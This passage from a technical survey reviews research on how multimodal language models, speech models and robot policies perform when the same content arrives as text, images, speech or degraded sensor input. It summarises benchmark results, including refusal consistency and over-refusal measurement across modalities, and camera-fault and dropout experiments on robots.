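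The experiment therefore provides little evidence about repair models that can use the remaining channels. In the linear example, replacing $X_2$ with the value predicted from $X_1$ removed the mismatch penalty completely. Electrocardiograms are well suited to this approach because any two of the six limb leads in a standard recording determine the other four by simple arithmetic.

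## Experiments that present the same content in another modality

A paired test presents the same content in different modalities, whereas removing a modality also removes information. For example, a tester might give a model the same exam question as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as a recording of someone reading it aloud. Because the content stays the same, information loss should be close to zero, and almost all of any drop in performance counts as mismatch penalty.

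The mismatch here is partial, because most models in these tests are general-purpose language models that trained on images or sound as well as text. But developers usually build such models on top of one that learned from text, so a paired test mainly measures how well knowledge and reasoning acquired through text carry over to images and sound.

### What a paired test has to control

An answer can change for reasons other than modality, the simplest being that the model misread or misheard the input. A model that reads a blurry 8 as a 3 will get a sum wrong however well it reasons. The tester should therefore also ask the model to transcribe the picture or recording, and analyse the correctly transcribed items separately.

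Keeping the content the same across modalities is harder than it seems. A picture of a sentence keeps every word, but replacing the word "ace" with a picture of a playing card might suggest "spade" or "gambling". A recording of the sentence loses spelling and punctuation and adds a tone of voice.

A model may also have trained on a public benchmark's typed questions and answers, so it could score higher on text than in another modality because it memorized them. Newly written questions rule this out.

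Models also sometimes change their answers for no good reason. To allow for this, the tester can run the text version twice and compute

$$\text{modality effect} = a_{TT} - a_{TI},$$

where $a_{TT}$ is the share of questions on which the two text runs agree and $a_{TI}$ is the share on which a text run and an image run agree. If these are 90 and 85 percent, modality accounts for only 5 of the 15 points of disagreement. Many testers instead set the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Identical prompts then nearly always get identical answers, but a harmless rewording could still change the answer, so it is better to word the two text runs slightly differently.

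### REST: typed text against pictures of text

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, introduced REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), which controls closely for misreading and memory. They gave 15 models each question as text, as an image of the text, and in a mixed form with part of the question typed and part in an image. In a fourth task, the model transcribed the image. The main results cover only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly.

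The questions come from three public benchmarks and a new one. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM-Symbolic contains mathematical word problems. The fourth, SoEBench, has 150 newly generated systems of equations that use only digits, basic operators and the letters A to E. To make the text easy to read, van Sprang and colleagues left out public questions with more than 800 characters or with mathematical typesetting, and rendered the rest in black on white at 200 dots per inch.

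They report three metrics. Let $f(q_m)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ in form $m$, let $C(q)$ be the number of forms in which it answers correctly, and let $N$ be the number of questions. The render-equivalence rate measures agreement:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{|\{q : f(q_{\text{text}}) = f(q_{\text{image}}) = f(q_{\text{mixed}})\}|}{N}.$$

The cross-modality failure rate is the share of solvable questions that the model fails in at least one form, and max modal coverage is the share it solves in at least one form:

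$$\text{CFR} = \frac{|\{q : 1 \le C(q) < 3\}|}{|\{q : C(q) \ge 1\}|}, \qquad \text{MMC} = \frac{|\{q : C(q) \ge 1\}|}{N}.$$

The table gives percentages averaged over the four question sets. The last column is for REST+, a harder version described below.

| Model | Agreement (RER) | Failure rate (CFR) | Images transcribed perfectly | Agreement on REST+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 99.0 | 67.6 |
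| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 98.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3 14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 95.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8 | 21.3 | 96.5 | 53.2 |
| Mistral Small | 73.6 | 23.9 | 98.4 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.0 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.6 | 31.7 | 98.8 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 98.3 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 36.8 |
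| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | 35.9 | 60.9 | 97.9 | 24.5 |
| InternVL3 2B | 32.9 | 63.7 | 90.7 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 79.3 | 90.3 | 14.1 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 94.0 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 70.3 | 5.8 |

Misreading explains little of the disagreement. When van Sprang and colleagues put the wrongly transcribed questions back in, no model's agreement fell by more than 1.6 points. The lowest score, from DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny, is slightly misleading because the model copied an example from the prompt instead of transcribing the equations. It therefore had no correctly transcribed puzzles and got zero for that quarter of its average. It averages 8.9 percent on the other three sets.

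Agreement also counts questions where a model gives the same wrong answer in all three forms. The share of questions that a model gets right in all three forms is $\text{MMC} \times (1 - \text{CFR})$. For Phi-4 on the word problems, this is $0.859 \times 0.427$, or 36.7 percent, so nearly all of its 37.5 percent agreement is on correct answers. DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny gives the same answer in all three forms on 20.3 percent of the same problems, but its failure rate (CFR) of 98.7 percent means it gets at most 1.3 percent right in every form, so almost all of its agreement is on wrong answers.

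Similar accuracy across forms can hide disagreement between a model's answers. On the equations, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 48.0 percent with text, 46.0 with the mixed form and 48.7 with images, but its three answers agreed on only 24.7 percent of the puzzles. Of the puzzles it solved in at least one form, it solved only about a third in all three.

It is unclear how much of that is due to modality, because REST doesn't include repeated text runs. Van Sprang and colleagues ran each form once, at temperature zero where they could. A model that solves half the puzzles in a set might be just as inconsistent across three typed rewordings of them. REST therefore probably overstates the effect of modality, especially for weaker models.

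van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better with text. The public benchmarks support this for most models, but the fresh equations are less clear. Text beat images for nine of the 15 models and images beat text for six, including InternVL3 2B, which scored 14.0 percent with text and 33.3 with images. Some of the advantage of text on public questions may come from memory, although the equations also contain far fewer words.

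Telling models to transcribe the image before solving the problem did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each question set. Qwen2.5-VL 32B gained 10.1 points on the equations but lost 3.5 on MMLU, and DeepSeek-VL2 Small lost about 13 points on both MMLU and ARC. These results cover only questions the models could already read, so there was little misreading to fix.

#### Resolution, fonts and colour

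REST+ tests whether the appearance of text affects models' answers. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images, nine covering every combination of three fonts and three resolutions, plus one coloured version. More versions of each question give a model's answers more chances to disagree, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those on REST.

Lowering the resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch cut Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement from 76.3 to 53.6 percent, while InternVL3 14B's fell only from 79.9 to 75.3 percent. These figures include questions that the models misread. Claude's share of perfect transcriptions fell from 94.3 to 57.4 percent, so misreading explains much of its drop in agreement.

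The choice of font changed most models' accuracy by less than two points. Most models did better with coloured text than with black, and several improved by more than 5 percent in relative terms with red or yellow. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so each colour's result is based on about 180 questions, and a gain of that size is only a few more correct answers.

### Newer models and real pictures

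*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one of two 2026 benchmarks that cover stronger models, tested models on 1,500 questions presented both as typed text and as images of that text. Two thirds of the questions also come with a separate picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 81.9 to 80.3 percent when the question was an image, but GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5 to 57.8. Larger models did not always lose less. InternVL3.5, with 241 billion parameters, lost 13.7 points, while the 7-billion-parameter MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3.

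Liu and colleagues checked that the images were faithful to the text, but they didn't limit the comparison to questions that each model could transcribe, so misreading may explain part of the gap. In preliminary tests on two smaller models, accuracy was lowest with very small type, and a handwriting-style font cut one model's MMLU score from 68.5 to 64.5 percent.

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words with pictures of what they mean. Their benchmark has 1,516 MMLU questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points, with an average drop of 19.6.

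One control restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size, to test whether longer inputs caused the drop. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score for all nine models tested. A second control replaced each word with an image of the written word, to separate the effect of using the model's visual part from that of recognising a picture.

| Model | Typed words | Images of the words | Pictures of the things |
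|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3 78B | 94.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 71.0 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

For the stronger models, nearly all of the drop comes from the pictures, but LLaVA-OneVision already fails when it has to read the words from an image.

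Gemini 3 Flash has the smallest gap of all 42 models, but Claude Opus 4.6 answers more questions correctly in both forms. Gemini's gap is small partly because its accuracy is lower in the original form. As with early and late fusion on Hateful Memes, ranking models by the size of the gap can place a less accurate model above a more accurate one.

The picture and text versions also don't have quite the same content. Two people matched pictures to concepts, choosing from four options each time, and were right 92.0 and 89.2 percent of the time. They had no surrounding sentence to help them, but each question has several pictures, so some meaning seems likely to be lost. Hua and colleagues also kept only questions that an older Gemini model answered correctly in text and got wrong when the key words were missing, so the pictures matter more than in an average question. When they rebuilt the benchmark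 with GPT-5-mini as the filter, the ranking of nine models stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, had an average gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not consistently narrow the gap, which grew for one version of Qwen3-VL and shrank for another. In REST, van Sprang and colleagues switched off or minimised extended reasoning in GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so those models might answer more consistently in normal use.

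Training helped more than prompting. When Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B further on questions with pictures in place of words, its gap fell from 23.2 to 16.7 points. Training it on the same questions in plain text widened the gap to 26.8 points.

### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

Presenting a document as an image instead of text can also affect whether a model follows it. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted the models' earlier answers, either as text or as an image of the same text. To get those earlier answers, they asked each question five times without the passage and kept only questions on which all five answers agreed. They then asked each question three times with the passage and counted the model as following it only if all three answers matched the passage.

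Let $F_I$ be the share of questions on which the model follows the image and $F_T$ the share on which it follows the text. Lee and colleagues define the image-over-text gap as

$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}.$$

Positive values mean that the model follows images more than text. The experiments also included pairs of passages, one as text and one as an image, that contradicted both the model's knowledge and each other. The table shows some of the results on ConflictQA, a dataset with passages written by language models.

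| Model | One passage | Two passages, image first | Two passages, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 4.4 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.1 | −69.0 | 73.8 |
| InternVL3 38B | 0.5 | −21.3 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

A gap of 42.9 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image two and a half times as often as the identical text. Because $G$ is a ratio, it can be large even when a model rarely follows either form. Because three answers must match, a low $F_T$ could reflect inconsistent answers as well as low reliance on the text.

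Lee and colleagues describe the preference between two conflicting passages as essentially arbitrary, but on this dataset the order of the passages explains much of it. Qwen2.5-VL 7B strongly favours whichever passage comes last, and its preference for images averages only 2.4 across the two orders. Claude follows the image and LLaVA follows the text in either order. A test with only one order could not distinguish these two patterns. The preferences also depend on the material. On a second dataset, which takes real passages and swaps the answer for another name, Claude's one-passage gap was 22.6, and GPT-4o's became negative.

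How the software prepares an image can matter as much as the model. When Lee and colleagues split images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, Qwen's gap on the second dataset fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The change may simply have made the passages harder to read, which would also make the model follow them less.

Simple remedies did little to reduce the gap. When the image came first, prompting GPT-5.4 to consider both sources raised its gap from 1.8 to 71.3. Fine-tuning Qwen on examples where the sources conflict reduced its gap from 73.8 to 52.0 when the text came first, but barely changed it when the image came first.

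### Speech in place of text

Developers usually make a speech language model by adding a speech encoder to a text model and training the result on recordings. The new model can do worse on speech than the original did on text, because the extra training may damage the text model's abilities and because speech may be a less effective way to reach those that remain.

In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of converting a text model into a speech model from the effect of spoken input. They built eight speech models from four text models, using about 1,600 hours of spoken instructions. They tested each speech model on typed and spoken versions of the same questions, and the original text model on the typed version. On average, the speech models scored 8.8 points lower than the text models on typed questions, and a further 16.5 points lower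 on spoken ones. Attributing the whole drop of about 25 points to modality would therefore overstate its effect by about half.

The gap tends to grow when a task takes more reasoning. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on six sets of mostly simple questions, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B given speech scored an average of only 3.1 points lower than its parent text model given text. On spoken mathematics, the difference was 7.9 points at elementary level, 18.7 at high-school level and 32.6 at college level. Some of this difference may come from formulas that are ambiguous when read aloud. Testing a text model on transcripts of the same recordings would help show how much.

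#### A pipeline that transcribes first

The natural baseline for a speech model is a pipeline in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers it. This baseline serves the same purpose as a reduced-input model in experiments that remove a modality. If the pipeline gives better answers, the speech model's remaining losses were avoidable.

With typed, transcribed and directly spoken questions, the total drop splits in two:

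$$\underbrace{s_{\text{typed}} - s_{\text{speech}}}_{\text{total drop}} = \underbrace{s_{\text{typed}} - s_{\text{pipeline}}}_{\text{lost in transcription}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{pipeline}} - s_{\text{speech}}}_{\text{lost beyond transcription}}$$

*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for several models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The speech recogniser is Whisper, a widely used open model from OpenAI.

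| Text model and its speech version | Typed | Pipeline | Direct speech | Lost in transcription | Lost beyond transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7 | 75.6 | 71.3 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Phi-4-7B, Phi-4-MM | 79.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeSTA2.5-Audio | 73.3 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 7.6 | −1.8 |

Two of the speech models did worse than the pipeline, so most of their drop was avoidable. DeSTA2.5-Audio did slightly better than the pipeline. All three rows use the same recogniser, so the different losses from transcription also reflect how well each text model handles imperfect transcripts.

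Pipelines used to outperform speech models by a much wider margin. Xiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Whisper with Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.06 and LLaMA-Omni, a speech model from the same family, scored 37.51. The gap is now small for the better models. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with direct audio as with a pipeline. Even when the recogniser got only 5 percent of words wrong, the best systems did worse than a model given the correct transcript.

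Models that process speech directly handle noise better than pipelines that transcribe it first, because a pipeline can't recover what the speech recogniser got wrong. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni, given the audio directly, beat a pipeline with a nearly identical language model under every noise condition. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.058 higher on average and 0.112 higher when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. This result comes from only one speech model.

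The two approaches can also make different mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples in which a speech model identified the right command even though noise had garbled the pipeline's transcript. In another example, the speech model correctly identified a request to play music but output "rock" instead of "rap", while the pipeline got the genre right. A single accuracy score would not distinguish a misunderstood request from one wrong word.

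#### Attempts to close the gap

Cui and colleagues designed TextPro-SLM to keep the strengths of a pipeline while adding information that a transcript leaves out. A modified Whisper produces a transcript and a numerical summary of how the speaker sounded. The language model receives both and is trained to answer as the original text model would. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, TextPro-SLM's average gap over the six question sets was 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 for an ordinary pipeline, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.5 for Kimi-Audio.

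Those averages mix positive and negative gaps. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Kimi-Audio scored 14.8 points higher with speech than its parent model did with text, presumably because of its further training. Without PIQA, TextPro-SLM still has the smallest average gap (1.1 points), but the pipeline (4.1) now beats both Qwen2.5-Omni (4.7) and Kimi-Audio (7.1). On the mathematics questions, TextPro-SLM's average gap was 5.0 points, compared with 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

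Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training favours the better ones. For each question, their model produced four answers from typed text and four from speech. Spoken questions earned a reward of

$$R = R_{\text{base}} + R_{\text{rep}} + R_{\text{beh}},$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ rewards a correct answer in the right format. The other two terms reward similarity to a correct answer that the model gave to the typed question. $R_{\text{rep}}$ compares the internal states of the network and $R_{\text{beh}}$ compares the meaning of the answers. The training compared spoken answers only with other spoken answers, since the typed ones were usually better and would have made every spoken one look like a failure.

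Training raised Phi-4-MM's score on spoken questions from 63.2 to 79.8 percent, slightly above the 79.4 percent that the original text model scored on typed ones. It also raised Phi-4-MM's score on typed questions from 78.4 to 83.8 percent, so the model's own gap between text and speech shrank from 15.2 points to 4.0. Part of the improvement may come from practice with the format, because the model trained on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions and the tests were also multiple-choice.

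#### Do internal representations explain the gap?

The reward for similar internal states is based on a repeated finding. van Sprang and colleagues found that models with more similar internal representations of matching images and words also gave more consistent answers on REST. Xiang and colleagues found the same for speech. Similarity explained 75 percent of the variance in the gap in models where they trained only a small set of added weights, and 39 percent in fully retrained models. These are correlations, and better training could account for both the more similar representations and the smaller gap.

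In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models matched questions with either a sound or an image, and changed the models' internal representations directly. Just before each model answered, they found three directions in its internal state that encoded the answer, and two others that predicted whether the sound and image answers would differ. Moving the state along the two predictive directions changed the answers no more than moving it along random ones. Moving the state along the answer directions for only one modality's input made the sound and image answers diverge, while making the same change for both mostly preserved agreement.

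The last result is almost inevitable, since pushing only one of two matching answers should make them differ. It doesn't explain why answers differ in normal use. The result for the predictive directions is more useful to developers because it shows that removing a signal that predicts disagreement may not remove the disagreement.

#### Synthetic voices and what speech adds

Researchers often turn written questions into speech with a synthesiser, which is cheap and keeps the words identical. Cui and colleagues used a single synthetic voice for their question-answering data. Xiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used synthetic speech for their training data, and discarded recordings in which Whisper got more than 10 percent of the words wrong. This filtering removes botched recordings, but also speech that is hard to recognise. People hesitate, restart sentences and talk over background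 noise, so a small gap between typed questions and clean synthetic speech may not hold for human speech. A direct test would have people record the same questions and compare typed, synthetic and human versions.

Speech also carries information that text lacks. Cui and colleagues tested whether models could identify a speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent. TextPro-SLM averaged 64.8 percent on these tasks and Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 58.7 percent. A plain transcript contains little of this information, so a pipeline that relies on one can match a speech model on exam questions and still be much worse at detecting a caller's distress.

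This limits what "same content" can mean. For a mathematics question, the answer should be the same whether the speaker is young or old, calm or upset. For "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, giving the same reply as to the typed words could be the mistake. A speech test therefore needs some items where only the words matter and others where the voice should change the answer. Recording the first kind in several voices also provides a noise control, since disagreement between voices can't come from the switch from text to speech. (All of this concerns spoken input. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, study a separate gap in the speech that models generate.)

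### Does safety behaviour carry over?

A model that learned which requests to refuse mainly from text might not apply the same rules to images and speech. Lee and colleagues found that three families of open models refused harmful requests less often, on average, when the requests were images.

A test should measure refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests alone. Suppose that switching from text to speech lowers refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 90 percent. If refusals of harmless requests also fall, from 10 to 5 percent, the model has become more permissive overall. If they instead rise to 15 percent, the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which needs a different fix.

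Misreading is also more misleading here than in exam questions. A model can't comply with a harmful request it fails to understand, so poor speech or image recognition can make it look safe. That apparent safety may disappear as the model's recognition improves. Experimenters therefore need to check that the model can transcribe the request.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) describes a paired design that covers both kinds of error. Each item combines an image with a typed request, and a language model rewrites the two as a single sentence with the same intent. An automated judge then gives a score $S$ of 1 for appropriate behaviour and 0 otherwise, which means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one normally. The measure of consistency is

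$$\Delta = S(\text{image and text}) - S(\text{text only}).$$

The average difference can be zero even when individual items changed in opposite directions, so the tester should also count the items that changed. The tester should check the rewritten versions too, because a case is easier to judge when a sentence states an intention that the image only implied.

Refusal rates miss cases in which the model answers but gives less help. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (2026) illustrates this with an emergency query to two models, AudioFlamingo and SALMONN. The typed version got detailed, actionable advice, while the spoken version got a generic reply. Neither reply was a refusal, but the difference would matter to someone who can't type in an emergency. One example can't show how common the problem is. To detect it, graders would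 have to rate how useful each reply is without knowing whether the question was typed or spoken.

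## Evidence from robots and from systems in use

In the experiments described so far, a model's answer to one test example did not affect the next example. The actions of a robot or car, however, determine what its sensors record next. A small error can put a robot in a position slightly unlike any in its training data, where further errors are more likely.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of steps spent off course is

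$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 \quad\text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

A test on recordings returns the policy to a correct position at every step, so a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps makes only $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 220$, that is about 0.2 mistakes per run. On the robot, the same policy would spend about 23 steps off course if it never recovered from a mistake. Real policies often recover, so this is a worst case, but it explains why testers distinguish open-loop tests, which compare a policy's outputs with a recording, from closed-loop tests, in which the outputs take effect.

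*AutoE2E* (2026) describes a driving model that had been tested only in open loop. In its first closed-loop run, in a simulator, the model left the road in four of five scenes within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control. The developers traced the failure to one input, the car's recent turning rate. In training, this history came from recorded drives, but in the simulator it came from the model's own steering, so small errors fed back into the next decision. When the developers replayed the scenes with the history set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even where the live run had drifted by 5 to 10 degrees. They have not yet let the model drive with the history removed. The example shows that an input can be present and accurate but still differ from training because it comes from a different source.

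Feedback can also help, because a robot can move to recover what it has lost, while a model tested on a fixed dataset cannot. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) tested a navigation policy whose cameras failed partway through a run. The policy succeeded in 74 percent of runs with two cameras, 85 percent with three and 92 percent with four. In one real-world trial, the robot stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point a working camera at its target, and carried on.

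The effect of an outage also depends on its length, and can change abruptly as the outage gets longer. *ADPerf* (2025) examined driving software whose tracking module drops an obstacle after it goes undetected for more than a second. If the obstacle reappears, the software treats it as a new object with no history and predicts its path badly. The bad predictions cause frequent replanning, and the car freezes. A test with half-second gaps could miss this failure.

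### When a robot's camera goes black or freezes

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T under two camera faults. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One camera showed the whole scene and another was on the robot's wrist. During a fault, one camera either sent black images or kept repeating its last image. The table shows results for π0.5 in simulation, with 150 runs per condition. The last three columns give the percentage of runs in which the robot moved an object it should have left alone, pressed hard on something for several steps, or exceeded a joint's speed limit.

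| Fault | Success, fault from the start | Success, fault after grasping | Moved other objects* | Sustained force* | Excess joint speed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 6.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 77.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

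*Fault from the start of the run.

Every run fails if the wrist camera freezes at the start, but most succeed if it freezes after the robot has grasped the object, partly because less of the task remains. A held object also moves with the gripper, so an old wrist image may stay roughly correct for a while.

Repeating the last frame is a common way to replace a lost camera image, but here it led to fewer successes than a black image in every case. An open-loop test might have favoured it, because the frozen image starts out correct and becomes wrong only as the robot moves. With the wrist camera frozen, the direction of the robot's movements matched that of an undisturbed run almost perfectly for the first second, but hardly at all between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the fault.

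Success rates also do not show differences in safety. When the wrist camera failed after the robot had grasped an object, GR00T dropped the object in 6.7 percent of runs with black images and 4.0 percent with frozen ones, although frozen images reduced task success more. A version trained without proprioception (data on the positions of the robot's own arm and gripper) dropped it in 42.7 percent of runs with black images.

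One of the remedies had a similar trade-off. Suh and colleagues replaced the encoding of the faulty image with the average encoding of normal training images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but it also raised the share of runs in which the robot disturbed other objects from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. They suggest that the robot may move less when it receives black images, and so disturb fewer objects, while the policy may treat the average encoding as a valid view and act on it.

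In another test, a real robot arm had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. The arm succeeded every time with both cameras working, nine times when the scene camera's image was black, five times when it was frozen, and never when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the black scene image, the arm touched something it shouldn't have.

The real trials confirmed that the wrist camera matters most. In simulation, frozen images also tended to push joints towards their limits, but the real trials didn't consistently reproduce this. Finding such disagreements is a main reason to test on real hardware, where friction, delays and flexible parts behave as they do in use. However, real trials give less precise estimates. For example, nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent.

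### Targeted dropout on a two-armed robot

Robot trials of dropout training are even rarer. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 100 human demonstrations of each of six tasks. Its inputs were images from three cameras, a written instruction and readings of its motor currents, which reflect contact with objects.

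Their method first measures how the network divides its attention among language, vision and motor currents. It then blanks whichever modality has the largest share, in up to 60 percent of training examples. The training loss also favours an even division:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the share of attention on modality $m$. The entropy $H$ is largest when all shares are equal, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. For comparison, Shikada and colleagues trained an ordinary policy and one with random dropout, which blanked a randomly chosen modality and lacked the entropy term.

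The policy plans its movements in short chunks. To simulate an unreliable camera feed, the experimenters blanked all three cameras with 10 percent probability each time the policy computed a new chunk. The table shows successes out of five trials.

| Task | Ordinary, full vision | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, full vision | Targeted, vision loss | Random, full vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
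| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unplug a cable | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

The ordinary policy lost 12 of its 14 successes when its vision cut out briefly. Most of that loss was probably avoidable, since the targeted policy completed 15 trials under the same kind of outage. The gaps in vision evidently didn't remove information these tasks required, so the ordinary policy's drop looks much more like a mismatch penalty than information loss.

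The total stayed at 15, but results varied between tasks. Unplugging improved from three successes to five, though losing vision probably didn't cause this. A policy with a true success rate of 60 percent would succeed in all five trials about 8 percent of the time. The targeted policy never closed the zipper, even with full vision, because it couldn't grasp the pull tab. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may make precise grasping harder, but their data don't establish this.

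#### Was it the targeting that helped?

The policy that Shikada and colleagues trained with random dropout did so badly with full vision that they never tested it under vision loss. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how well that policy would cope with an outage. It also can't isolate the effect of targeting the dropout, because the random version also lacked the entropy term.

The attention shares suggest that the entropy term may have produced much of the balance between modalities. Before dropout began, the term alone had brought the shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents. Targeted dropout then lowered vision's share to 0.19, but the shares returned to exactly their pre-dropout values when dropout stopped for the last part of training. With random dropout, vision's share ended at 0.95. Training one policy with only the entropy term, and another with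 the term plus random dropout, would show whether targeting adds anything.

#### How smoothly the robot moved

Shikada and colleagues also measured how abruptly the robot's commands changed when a new chunk arrived. They calculated the length of the change in each arm's command vector (six joint angles and the gripper) and added the two lengths.

| Average change in commands | With vision | Without vision | Average ratio within a trial |
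|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.012 | 0.039 | 3.12 |
| Targeted policy | 0.010 | 0.022 | 2.29 |

Both policies jerked when vision disappeared, but the targeted one jerked less. Measuring jerk suits small robot studies because each trial provides many readings, compared with a single yes-or-no result for success. It needs to be considered alongside success because a robot that stood still would have a perfect jerk score.

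The outages were short. At a 10 percent loss rate, the chance that three given consecutive chunks all lack vision is one in a thousand. The study therefore tests an unreliable connection rather than a broken camera, which could give very different results. The targeted policy had also trained with the same kind of blanking, so the test conditions partly matched its training.

### Do robots use their instructions?

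Robot policies can also fail to use an input they appear to need. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, swapped left and right, named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

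Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and especially to reversed directions. They reacted comparatively little to rephrasing, which is desirable, but they also reacted comparatively little when the instruction named absent objects, which is a weakness. The experiment shows that language affects the models' actions, but not that they interpret it correctly, because Wulff and Cangelosi scored every output against the original demonstration. The test was also open-loop, so it can't show whether the changes would have altered the outcome of a task.

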